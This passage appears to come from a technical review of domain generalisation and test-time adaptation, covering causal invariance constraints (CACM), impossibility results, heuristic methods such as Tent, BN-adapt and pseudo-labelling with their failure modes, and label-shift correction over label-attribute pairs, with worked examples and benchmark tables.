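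The selected relation needs a further assumption, which Kaur and colleagues give in a footnote. If 80% of cases with c = 1 have label 1, and a dataset includes all cases with label 1 but only half of those with label 0, then label 1 makes up 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, of the recorded cases with c = 1. The selection rule has changed p(y|c), which the theorem requires to stay fixed. To avoid this, c must determine y completely, or the noise in y must be unrelated to whatever drives the selection. The theorem doesn't depend entirely on this relation, because constraints between c and z already conflict for causal and confounded attributes. One kind requires conditioning on y and the other forbids it.

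The causal direction between c and y matters more. The theorem applies to the canonical graph, in which c causes y. In a supplement, Kaur and colleagues reverse the arrow and rederive the constraints. When y causes c, y is never a collider between c and z, and the constraint c ⊥ z | y, e holds under all four relations between the attribute and the label, even if c differs between domains. A developer who knows that a task is anti-causal can therefore use this one constraint for all four. If the task is causal or its direction is unknown, the developer also has to know how the attribute relates to the label.

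### Choosing the constraint for each dataset

As a remedy, Kaur and colleagues propose an algorithm called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user declares how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM looks up the matching constraint. If the data do not fit the canonical graph, the user supplies a full causal graph, and CACM checks which variables separate c from each attribute. CACM then adds one penalty per attribute to the training loss, using the same measure of distance between distributions as Veitch and colleagues. The training data must record the attributes, but the trained model takes only x as input.

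The main experiments used three sets of images, coloured MNIST, small NORB and Waterbirds. In coloured MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases. Kaur and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a model that learns only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Small NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories, and lighting predicts the category in training but not in the test. To create shifts in two attributes at once, they rotated the digits, varied the direction from which the toys were photographed, and added darkness or rain to the Waterbirds images.

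The table gives percentage accuracy on the unseen domain. For Waterbirds, it gives accuracy for the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background.

| Dataset and shifting attributes | Ordinary training | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| MNIST, both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
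| Small NORB, viewing direction | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Small NORB, both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM's advantage is large when the label affects the attribute. On coloured MNIST, the best other method, IRM, scored 50.0%, which is no better than chance. The methods differ little for attributes that are independent of the label. This fits the theory, because c then satisfies all five constraints in the table and a fixed choice is less likely to be wrong. With colour and rotation combined, CACM has the best result, but its 54.1% is only slightly better than chance.

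Part of CACM's advantage comes from extra information. On MNIST and small NORB, CACM received the attribute that the label affects, while the other methods received only the images and the domain. On the single-attribute version of Waterbirds, all the methods had the same information, and CACM led by 6 points. In a separate test on synthetic data, Kaur and colleagues let the other methods treat each value of the attribute as a domain. The best of them reached 75.0% and CACM reached 89.3%, so recording the attribute was not enough without knowing its relation to the label.

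A comparison on small NORB tests the choice of constraint more directly, because only the constraint changes:

| Constraint on lighting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| f(x) ⊥ z | 72.7 |
| f(x) ⊥ z \| e | 76.2 |
| f(x) ⊥ z \| y | 79.7 |
| f(x) ⊥ z \| y, e | 85.4 |

Lighting is causally related to the label, so the constraint must condition on y. Each domain contains different toys, so c differs between domains and the constraint must also condition on e. On MNIST, where the digits in every domain come from the same distribution, also conditioning on e raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

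Even the least accurate of these constraints beat ordinary training, which reached 65.5%. A wrong constraint can therefore still help if the developer chooses its penalty weight well. But when Kaur and colleagues increased the weight for the wrong constraint f(x) ⊥ z | e, accuracy fell below 40%, while the correct constraint gave stable results at every weight they tried.

Kaur and colleagues chose the settings for all methods, including the strength of the penalties, using labelled validation data from the test distribution. For Waterbirds, they also used such data to decide when to stop training. The comparison is fair in that every method had this help, but a developer without labels from the test distribution could not make the same choices. The accuracy of a model trained with a wrong constraint depends heavily on the constraint's weight, so the results may understate the damage such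 a constraint would do in practice.

The image experiments also cover only independent and causal attributes. Kaur and colleagues tested confounded and selected attributes on synthetic data with two input features. As the theory predicts, the conditional constraint did better for causal and selected attributes, and the unconditional constraint did better for confounded attributes. However, p(y|c) also changes in the confounded dataset, so it is not a clean test. The label is one step higher than c implies in 22.5% of training cases but in no test cases.

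### From training constraints to adaptation

Kaur and colleagues, like Veitch and colleagues, study penalties applied during training. Both groups prove theorems about a predictor that stays the same in every target domain. They judge it by whether its predictions or expected loss stay the same when a spurious attribute changes. Test-time adaptation instead happens after training, uses target inputs, and usually aims for accuracy on the current target.

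Sun and colleagues nevertheless cite the two papers for the claim that "no single adaptation method can work under all forms of distribution shift". They offer this as a caveat about their own method, and go on to name covariate shifts that the method probably cannot handle. Alexander D'Amour co-wrote both their paper and the one by Veitch and colleagues, so a simple misreading is unlikely. Sun and colleagues may be using "adaptation" loosely, to mean any attempt to correct for a shift.

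The general lesson carries over, since the right correction depends on the structure of the shift during use as well as in training. One constraint also applies directly. Some adaptation methods force the model's features to have the same distribution on target inputs as on source inputs, which amounts to imposing f(x) ⊥ e, where e records whether an input comes from the source or the target. If the distribution of the features c has changed, they violate this constraint, and forcing them to match would discard useful information. A method cannot impose constraints such as f(x) ⊥ z | y on the target data, because the labels y are unavailable.

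The impossibility theorem itself does not carry over, because an adaptation rule can return a different predictor for each target. Suppose the two labels are equally common, c indicates the right label 80% of the time, and z equals the label in a share q of target cases. Suppose also that c and z are independent given the label and that the model can read both from the input. A predictor that uses only c is wrong 20% of the time for every q. An adaptation rule can do better by counting how often c and z agree, which happens in a share

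0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

of the inputs. If they agree 74% of the time, q is 0.9, and following z reduces the error to 10%. If they agree 26% of the time, q is 0.1, and predicting the opposite of z also gives an error of 10%.

A fixed predictor that followed z would be wrong 90% of the time when q is 0.1, so requiring risk invariance rules it out. The adaptation rule would never use that predictor at that value of q. The rule's error changes with q, so it is not risk-invariant, but with enough data it never does worse than the predictor that uses only c. Sun and colleagues rely on the same possibility when they argue that an adapted model can outperform an invariant one. Their graph is also anti-causal, so Theorem 3.1 would not apply to their setting even if we compared only training constraints.

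The adaptation rule works only because it assumes that c is still right 80% of the time. If the labels' associations with both c and z have reversed, c is right 20% of the time and z 10% of the time. They still agree on 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74% of inputs, so the rule still follows z, but it is now wrong 90% of the time. The distribution of unlabelled inputs is the same as before, so those inputs cannot remove the ambiguity in p_t(y|x). This ambiguity is the missing step between the training theorems and the claim about adaptation.

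Jhawar and Wang state this result for a rule that chooses from a fixed list of actions, including leaving the model alone. They prove in Theorem 1 that if two equally likely targets produce the same unlabelled evidence but have different best actions, any rule that uses only this evidence picks a wrong action at least half the time on average. In their example, both targets have the same p(x) over three possible inputs. Adapting the model reduces its expected loss from 0.5625 to 0.25 on one target, but raises it from 0.21 to 0.5275 on the other. Any rule's expected loss, averaged over the two targets, is therefore at least 0.156 higher than it would be with the best action for each.

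Some wrong choices are unavoidable even when the evidence matches only partly. The chance of a wrong choice is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, no rule can be right more than 60% of the time on average.

Jhawar and Wang also show how two shift structures can require opposite actions. In the one-dimensional model, readings for two classes cluster around −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the source threshold is 0. A method called RECENTER moves the threshold to the mean of the target readings. If that mean is 1, a change in the sensor could have moved every reading up by 1, or the share of the positive class could have risen from 50% to 75%.

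| Cause of the new mean | Error with the old threshold | Error after RECENTER |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved every reading up by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive class rose to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

When the positive class becomes more common, the best threshold moves down, but RECENTER moves its threshold up. A rule based only on the mean cannot distinguish the two cases. In this example the full set of readings would help, because the clusters lie around −1 and 3 in one case and around −2 and 2 in the other.

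More evidence therefore helps when it separates targets with different best actions. Theorem 2 of Jhawar and Wang shows that a rule can choose without avoidable loss if and only if all targets compatible with the evidence share at least one best action. The rule does not have to identify the target completely, and for a narrow enough family of shifts one method may work every time. The claim by Sun and colleagues holds because "all forms of distribution shift" includes pairs of shifts that share the same inputs but need different predictions.

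### What the training theorem leaves open

Theorem 3.1 limits algorithms with one fixed constraint, so it does not exclude algorithms that switch between constraints. CACM switches according to the user's declaration. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to choose the constraint from data instead. Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidates, each corresponding to a different causal structure: f(x) ⊥ e | y, y ⊥ e | f(x), and f(x) ⊥ e. During training, it measures how much the representation violates each candidate and gives the most weight to the least violated one. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right constraint and remain useful, but must discard information about the label to satisfy a wrong one.

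SaCRL needs labelled data from at least two source domains, and p(x), p(x|y) and p(y|x) must all vary between them. On synthetic data with 5,000 cases, it identified the true structure in at least 95% of runs. Behnam and Wang also simulated data from three published causal networks, and it was right in 75% to 95% of those runs, depending on the test. A method that always named the same structure would have been right on at most three of those five tests.

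Its results on images are less clear. On a version of coloured MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM, but this is still below chance for a task with two labels. A method that always used f(x) ⊥ e | y, which Behnam and Wang consider the right constraint for this task, scored only 10.3%. Colour matches the label in 10% of the test cases, so that model had apparently learned little except colour. Choosing the right constraint evidently does not ensure that training will satisfy it in a useful way. Like Kaur and colleagues, Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on the test domain.

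They also applied SaCRL to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It chose one structure when they held out photographs or cartoons and another when they held out paintings or sketches. Statistical tests rejected all three candidate constraints in every case, so Behnam and Wang describe the chosen structure as the closest one available rather than the true one. SaCRL also learns only from differences between source domains, and without target data it cannot detect whether the target differs in some other way.

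A few target labels would add information that neither training theorem uses. *When few labeled target data suffice (2025)* analyses fine-tuning several starting models on such labels, under different kinds of shift. In one kind, the label affects the inputs differently in each domain. If these differences occur only along some directions in input space, then the distribution of the inputs along the remaining directions, given the label, is the same in every domain. Data from several labelled source domains can be used to find these stable directions, which give a starting point for fine-tuning as long as the target differs only along directions that already vary among the sources.

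A method with a different goal also falls outside the theorem. Sun and colleagues aim for the best predictions on the current target, without requiring equal performance everywhere. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* instead measures how many steps a model takes after a shift until its excess loss stays below a chosen level with high probability. Excess loss is relative to the model that best satisfies the method's unlabelled objective near the starting weights, so a model can recover fully by this standard and still be far from the best predictor.

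The guarantees rest on an assumption that links the unlabelled objective ψ to the true loss ℓ. For all weights near the starting point,

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

where α is positive and ζ allows for some error. When ζ is small compared with the first term, a small step that improves the unlabelled objective also reduces the true loss. Target inputs alone cannot confirm this, because ℓ depends on the missing labels. In the two-input example, an objective that strengthens the source rule may reduce the loss while that rule is still mostly right, but it increases the loss once the association between inputs and labels has reversed.

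## What do heuristic test-time methods assume without saying so?

Most test-time methods optimize a quantity that can be computed from the inputs without labels, such as the model's confidence, on the assumption that accuracy will improve too. They do not specify which parts of the data-generating process have changed, but this is still an assumption about the shift because it links the observed p_t(x) to the missing p_t(y|x).

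### Re-estimated normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes an internal feature h, subtracts a mean m, divides by a standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

h → γ(h − m)/s + β

During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean and standard deviation of its inputs from the current batch. At test time, it normally uses averages of these statistics stored from the source data. BN-adapt, one of the simplest test-time methods, replaces the stored averages with the target batch's own mean and standard deviation.

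Re-estimating a feature's mean and spread on the test data works well if the shift has moved or stretched the feature equally for every class, as a darker camera might. But the mean also depends on how common each class is. A feature that responds to cloudy patches in the lungs would have a lower average in Indiana than at Mount Sinai simply because fewer of the Indiana patients have pneumonia. Re-estimating the mean would then raise the feature's normalized value for healthy films, which could cause false alarms.

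RECENTER, Jhawar and Wang's one-dimensional rule, isolates this problem. In the earlier example, the readings were around −2 and +2 with unit variance, and the target mean was 1. Recentring helped if a sensor had moved every reading, but it raised the error from 2.3% to 11.9% if 75% of cases had become positive.

A positive case is e^(4x) times as likely as a negative one to produce a reading x. Positive cases are three times as common, so the two classes are equally likely where 3e^(4x) = 1, which gives x = −(ln 3)/4, or about −0.27. The best threshold is therefore slightly below zero, but RECENTER raises it to 1. The ideal correction would reduce the error only from 2.3% to 1.9%, which is far less than the error RECENTER adds by moving the threshold in the wrong direction.

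The paper's Proposition 2 extends this to every class imbalance in the model. When only the class proportions have changed, recentring on the true target mean is always worse than leaving the threshold alone. Corollary 2 shows that every non-zero mean between −2 and 2 is ambiguous in the same way as the mean of 1.

Even when the sensor explanation is right, a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the mean. Jhawar and Wang prove that recentring a batch of n readings helps only if the sensor change exceeds about √5/√n. With 100 readings, changes smaller than about 0.22 are not worth correcting.

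The order in which cases arrive matters too. If a stream delivers only positive cases for a while, the batch mean is close to 2, so RECENTER places its threshold in the middle of the positive class and misclassifies half of it.

RECENTER is a theoretical device, and a network has many layers that could compensate. But *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a four-class simulation. Subtracting the batch mean restored the classifier's original performance when the classes were equally common, as in training. When the proportions changed, the pattern of errors depended on the distance between class means and the severity of the imbalance. Making some classes of CIFAR-10 photographs much rarer than others also affected networks with re-estimated normalisation statistics.

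### Entropy minimisation

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, also adjusts the normalisation layers, but it uses gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident. Its objective is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p(ŷ = c) log p(ŷ = c)

The sum runs over the classes c. With two classes and natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for a 50% prediction, 0.50 for an 80% prediction, and close to zero for a nearly certain one.

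*WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual motivation for minimising entropy, that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. For a foggy photograph of a dog, the network may still score "dog" above "cat", but by a smaller margin. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, identify a deeper assumption, that the true decision boundary runs through a sparse region of inputs. Minimising entropy helps in that case because it pushes the model's boundary away from dense clusters. They add that the trained model's boundary must already be roughly right.

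In the one-dimensional example, this assumption is more useful than the one behind RECENTER because looking for the gap between the clusters works for both shifts. After the sensor change, the clusters lie around −1 and 3, and the emptiest point between them is 1, exactly where the threshold should be. When 75% of cases are positive, the emptiest point is about −0.37, and a threshold there has an error of 2.0%, close to the best possible 1.9%.

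The danger is that entropy can fall even further if the threshold leaves the gap. If the threshold moves far beyond all the readings, the model gives every input the same label with near certainty, so the entropy is almost zero.

To see how this could happen, write the probability of label 1 as p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's score. The derivative of the entropy is

dH/du = −u p(1 − p)

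A small step that lowers the entropy raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. If the model could adjust every score separately, each prediction would become more confident. But the model uses the same parameters for every input, so updates driven by a common kind of input can push the scores of a rarer kind in the same direction.

In the two-input example, the source model gives input a an 80% chance of label 1 and input b a 20% chance, so their scores are 1.39 and −1.39. Suppose adaptation can change only a shared offset added to both scores. Each copy of a pushes the offset up as strongly as each copy of b pushes it down, but a makes up 74% of the batch, so the offset rises until b also gets label 1.

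The adapted rule always predicts 1. As before, this halves the error under label shift and raises it from 20% to 35.6% under covariate shift. It can also raise the error under a milder label shift. If 70% of cases have label 1, *a* makes up 62% of the inputs and the offset still drifts upwards. The adapted rule is then wrong 30% of the time, while the source rule would have kept its 20% error. Real networks have more parameters to adjust, so this outcome is possible but not inevitable.

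*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same failure in models that separate an object from its background. Entropy minimisation can amplify the majority prediction until the model's mask becomes useless. If a tumour covers 3% of an image, a mask that labels everything as background is right for 97% of the pixels but misses the whole tumour. The paper proposes giving foreground and background equal weight and adapting only the text prompts of a vision-language model, leaving its encoders unchanged.

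Low entropy is also the wrong goal when the inputs do not determine the label. Corrales and Ríos Insua point out that entropy minimisation assumes each input has one correct label. If the true probability of pneumonia given a chest X-ray is 80%, predicting 99% does not change the diagnosis, but it raises the expected log loss from 0.50 to 0.93. It would also mislead a doctor who uses the probability to decide on further tests.

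### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-label methods train the model on its own predictions. In the simplest version, the model predicts the most likely label ŷ for each target input, then updates its weights to reduce −log p(ŷ|x), as if ŷ were correct. This helps if most of the predictions are right and the mistakes don't follow a pattern the model can learn.

Pseudo-labels pull harder on uncertain predictions than entropy minimisation does. With two classes, the pull on the score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. For a 55% prediction, the pull is 0.45, compared with 0.05 under entropy minimisation. Because a pseudo-label turns a near tie into a firm training target, methods often use only selected inputs or try to improve the labels first. CoTTA, for instance, combines predictions over several altered versions of an input, according to *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*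 (2026), which also notes the computation this requires.

Combining predictions can remove random mistakes but not shared ones. In the two-input example, if the association between inputs and labels has reversed, 80% of the source rule's pseudo-labels are wrong, and every copy of the model makes the same mistakes.

Language models that learn from their own answers face a similar problem. In their survey, Niu and colleagues describe methods that sample many answers to a question and train the model on the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 35% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%. As it draws more samples, the wrong answer becomes more likely to be the most common. Training on that answer would make the mistake more frequent, although the method can help on questions where the right answer is already the most common.

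### Agreement and auxiliary tasks

MEMO, another method from the early 2020s, can adapt to a single input. It makes several altered copies of the input, for example by cropping or recolouring an image, and averages the model's predictions. As Liang and colleagues explain, it then minimises the entropy of that average. If the model gives label 1 a 90% chance on one copy and a 10% chance on another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average has the maximum of 0.69. For the average to have low entropy, the predictions must agree across copies as well as be confident.

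Some methods update the model so that its predictions agree across altered copies of an input. The update can use one input at a time, so the mix of classes in a batch does not affect it. But these methods assume that the alterations preserve the label and that agreement indicates a correct answer. Rotating a handwritten 6 can turn it into a 9, and recolouring a traffic light can change its meaning. Brightening a chest film leaves the hospital's metal token in place, so the copies may all agree because the model is relying on the token. Agreement also does not show how common each class is. After a pure label shift, in which only the class frequencies change, a film has the same altered copies as before, even though the correct probability of each diagnosis has changed.

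Test-time training replaces confidence with performance on another task that supplies its own answers. A program might rotate each image by a random multiple of 90 degrees and ask the network to identify the rotation. As Xiao and Snoek describe it, the network has shared layers θ_e, a head θ_m for the main task, and a head θ_a for the auxiliary task. Before use, a developer trains all three on

L_m(x_s, y_s; θ_e, θ_m) + L_a(x_s; θ_e, θ_a)

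where L_m and L_a are the losses for the two tasks. During use, the method updates θ_e to reduce L_a on the target inputs, then combines the new θ_e with the old θ_m to predict the label.

Updating a model on an auxiliary task, such as predicting an image's rotation, helps if features that improve that task also improve the main one. This is plausible for a blurred photograph of a car, where recognising both the car and its rotation requires clear outlines. It is less plausible for a microscope slide, which has no natural upright position. The auxiliary task also cannot reveal changes in how annotators label images, because their decisions do not affect an image's rotation.

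Xiao and Snoek warn that a model can overfit to the auxiliary task, which is why developers train both tasks together. The later method TTT++ also matches the distribution of target features to that of training features, which can do harm if some classes have become more or less common.

Wang and colleagues gave the risk of overfitting as one reason to prefer entropy minimization to auxiliary tasks. They argued that too much progress on an auxiliary task could interfere with the main one, whereas Tent did not need special measures to limit its updates. Later results on long or ordered streams make this claim about Tent hard to accept in general.

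### When does an unlabelled objective point the right way?

All methods that use gradient steps rely on the kind of alignment that *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* assumes, in which the gradient of the unlabelled loss ψ points sufficiently along the gradient of the true loss. A larger α means stronger alignment, and a larger ζ allows more error.

Under this assumption and several conditions on the smoothness of the losses, the paper bounds how long a simple gradient method takes to recover after a shift. To bring the excess loss below ε with a fixed high probability, it needs at most on the order of

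C/(Bα²ε) × log((Δ + ε)/ε)

steps. Here B is the batch size, Δ limits the size of the shift, and C measures how strongly successive inputs depend on each other. When ζ is zero, no method that learns only from noisy gradients of ψ can do better by more than the logarithmic factor and constants.

Weak alignment therefore slows recovery. In a one-dimensional simulation, halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the recovery time from 19 steps to 77. Reducing the batch from 16 inputs to 4 increased it from 19 to 82. Dependence between inputs has a similar effect to a smaller batch. If C is 5, a batch of 64 provides about as much information as 13 independent inputs.

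The guarantee also requires ζ/(αμ) to be at most εδ/2, where δ is the permitted chance of failure and μ describes how sharply the true loss curves around its minimum. For an excess loss ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is 0.0025. The paper calls this condition necessary for any algorithm, but its lower bound on recovery time does not establish this by itself, because the bound remains finite when the condition fails.

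The assumptions also imply that, among models near the starting weights, the one that does best on the unlabelled objective has a true loss within ζ/(2αμ) of the lowest true loss among them. A much better model may exist further away.

Alignment cannot be confirmed without labels, so the researchers measured it on labelled benchmark datasets. They tested Tent on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur and fog. The average alignment was positive on all three datasets, and Tent improved accuracy on every corruption. But the size of the alignment was less informative than its sign, because stronger alignment did not consistently mean a larger gain. Accuracy rose by 14.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100-C, where alignment was 0.705, and by 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, where it was only 0.066.

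### The case for using heuristics

Those gains are the main argument for heuristic methods. They are large and appear on all three collections, and Tent achieves them with only a batch of inputs and a trained model that outputs probabilities and allows gradient calculations. By contrast, the training constraints of Veitch and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues require a record of the spurious attribute and knowledge of the causal structure. A developer who downloads a finished model may be unable to provide either.

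Defenders can also argue that heuristics help where they are most needed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares Tent, BN-adapt and EATA on CIFAR-10-C. Tent helped most on average, and its advantage was greatest on the noisiest and most severe corruptions.

EATA adds safeguards that can make such updates more reliable. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that low-entropy images contributed most to Tent-style adaptation on photographs with added noise, and that including images with very high entropy could reduce accuracy. EATA therefore ignores any input whose entropy exceeds a threshold E₀ and weights each remaining input by exp(E₀ − H), where H is its entropy, so that more confident predictions count for more.

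EATA also skips inputs whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones. This saves computation, and it may also limit the influence of a class that arrives many times in a row. Finally, it penalises changes to weights that were important on source-like data:

penalty = Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight i, and ω_i is its estimated importance. The penalty is meant to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model gets worse on the old kind of input as it adapts to a new kind.

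SAR optimizes for weights at which the entropy is both low and insensitive to small changes in those weights. CoTTA restores some parameters to their original values during use, and a developer can periodically reset the entire model. These measures can prevent errors from accumulating over a long stream, but they cannot correct an error in the source rule, because a reset restores that rule.

A developer might accept an assumption that often holds, with safeguards in case it fails, because not adapting can also increase error. Across 675 simulated deployments on CIFAR-100-C, Jhawar and Wang found that never adapting gave an average error 5.0 percentage points higher than choosing the best of five options for each deployment.

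### Where the gains disappear

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the TTAB benchmark in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* and found that no existing method handled all common classes of shift, even with settings tuned using information unavailable in practice. The published version covers nine algorithms. It also reports that their success varied greatly with the quality of the starting model, and that settings were very difficult to choose because each update depends on earlier batches.

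*Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) also found that, under shifts between domains, the label-free methods it tested did not consistently beat a model that only used the target batch's normalisation statistics. Tent showed substantial forgetting when it took ten gradient steps per update. A method that requested fewer than 300 target labels far outperformed all the label-free methods.

The same heuristic can raise accuracy on one network and lower it on another. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) applied Tent to ImageNet-C, a large collection of corrupted photographs, at the highest severity. The classes arrived in shuffled order, so long runs of one class cannot explain the results. The table gives percentage accuracy.

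| Network | Normalises over | No adaptation | Tent | Tent with a penalty on redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | A batch of images | 31.5 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Groups of features within an image | 30.6 | 25.1 | 50.7 |
| Vision transformer | All features at a position in an image | 29.9 | 47.9 | 60.9 |

The two ResNet-50 networks start with almost the same accuracy, but Tent helps one and harms the other. Whether a heuristic works therefore depends on the starting model and the parameters the method is allowed to change, as well as on p(x) and p(y|x).

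The large improvements in the last column suggest that better safeguards can overcome some failures. In a separate comparison on one kind of noise, Tent reached only 6.1% with the second network, but adding a penalty on lopsided predictions raised this to 43.0%. However, this penalty assumes that the classes remain roughly balanced after the shift. If one class has become much more common, the penalty can push correct predictions towards other labels. In *RLSbench*, Tent and BN-adapt lost much of their accuracy under large changes in label proportions unless the researchers corrected for those proportions.

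Ordered streams are difficult because each batch can have very different class proportions even if the whole stream does not. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) describes a common way to simulate this, in which a Dirichlet distribution controls the mix of classes. A small concentration parameter produces batches that a few classes dominate. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* used such streams to test Tent on ImageNet-C:

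| Concentration parameter | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stream | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 |

Tent tolerates moderate dependence well and loses accuracy only in the most extreme stream. Some real cameras may produce streams like that, since consecutive frames often show the same object. The alignment becomes negative at the same point as the average change in accuracy, which supports the theory. Engineers can't use the alignment as a warning signal, though, because calculating it requires labels.

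Jhawar and Wang tested order more directly by presenting the same images in two arrangements. They compared five options: leaving the model alone, re-estimating the normalisation statistics, and applying Tent, DeYO or ROID. DeYO filters out confident predictions that seem to rest on poor evidence. ROID combines weight averaging with a correction for class proportions, among other measures. On CIFAR-100-C, reordering the images changed which option was best in 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which includes photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it did so in 33 of 36 pairs. Leaving the model alone was best for every ordered DomainNet-126 stream.

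Of the 675 deployments on CIFAR-100-C, leaving the model unchanged was best in 339, ROID in 277, Tent in 34 and DeYO in 25. A method's average gain can therefore hide many cases in which no update would have been better. These counts do not measure how often adaptation helps in practice, because Jhawar and Wang chose the mix of corruptions and streams and used one main family of models.

A method can also lose accuracy just by running for longer. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, the accuracy of BN-adapt and EATA rose steadily over a stream of 256 batches without resets, whereas Tent's rose and fell. An evaluation that stops early could therefore mislead readers about Tent's long-term behavior.

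The standard tests cover spurious attributes less thoroughly. *MoETTA* (2025) notes that ImageNet-C has become the usual benchmark for mixed shifts but omits changes such as a new background behind the same object. The paper proposes a broader mixture that adds sketches, artistic renditions and other unusual images. Strong results on corrupted photographs alone are weak evidence of how a method will perform with a network that has learned to rely on a background or a hospital's token.

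Confidence filters offer limited protection against this. Suppose that, in the source data, core features c indicate the right label 80% of the time and a spurious attribute z does so 90% of the time, independently given the label. With two equally common labels, a well-calibrated model is 97% confident when c and z agree. When they disagree, it follows z with 69% confidence. If z later matches the label only 10% of the time, c and z agree on 26% of inputs, and a filter that keeps only the most confident predictions would select this group. The filter would remove inputs on which the model is right only about 3% of the time, but 69% of the predictions left for the model to reinforce would still be wrong.

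## What does a method gain, and risk, by committing to one structure?

A confidence filter cannot correct for the reversed attribute in this example, but a developer who had recorded z in the training data could do so with Sun and colleagues' Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation. The method commits to one structure: p(x|y, z) stays fixed, and only p(y, z), the frequency of each combination of label and attribute, may change. If z is a patient's sex, pneumonia may become rarer, or more common among men than among women, but X-rays of women with pneumonia must look the same in the source and the target.

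### Label shift on pairs

This is label shift with the pair m = (y, z) as the label, so the earlier correction applies to pairs:

p_t(y, z|x) ∝ p_s(y, z|x) p_t(y, z) / p_s(y, z)

The user needs only y, so the last step adds up the probabilities of all pairs that contain the same label:

p_t(y|x) = Σ p_t(y, z|x), with the sum over z

Suppose that y and z usually match in the source and usually differ in the target. The table follows one film through the correction.

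| Pair (y, z) | Model's output | Share of source | Share of target | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The source model gives label 1 a probability of 0.50 + 0.05 = 55%. The correction lowers it to 40%, so the prediction changes to 0. The film probably has z = 1, which indicated label 1 in the source but indicates label 0 in the target.

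To apply the correction, a developer first trains a classifier with one output for each pair. If z is easier to recognise than the disease, the network may learn little about the disease, and reweighting cannot restore features that it never learned. Sun and colleagues reduce this risk with *logit adjustment*, which trains the network towards

p_b(m|x) ∝ p_s(m|x) / p_s(m)

These are the probabilities that would hold if every pair were equally common, so that knowing z would not help predict y. Multiplying them by p_s(m) and then rescaling recovers the source probabilities.

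The method then calibrates the network on labelled source data held out from training, using one temperature for all the scores and a separate offset for each pair. In an experiment on chest radiographs, accuracy fell and varied more between runs without this step, and a large gap opened between the method and a version given the true p_t(y, z). Calibration therefore seems to matter mainly for estimating the new proportions.

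That estimate comes from the EM procedure used for ordinary label shift, with pairs in place of labels. A small batch may contain few examples of some pairs, so Sun and colleagues also give a version that adds a fixed number of imaginary cases to each pair's count. The classifier does not change during use, so a developer can adapt the same one to many targets without retraining it.

### What adaptation adds to invariance

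The main experiments use coloured MNIST and CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients. For MNIST, the label is whether a digit is below 5, and z is its colour. For CheXpert, the label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and z is the patient's sex. A model could easily use sex as a shortcut because it is easier to predict than effusion. A simple classifier reaches an AUC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion.

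Sun and colleagues built 21 target distributions for each dataset by mixing two extremes in steps of five percentage points. The label and the attribute were perfectly associated in both extremes, but in opposite directions. The source distribution was close to one of these extremes. On MNIST, the method adapted to batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images. Each CheXpert target contained 512 radiographs.

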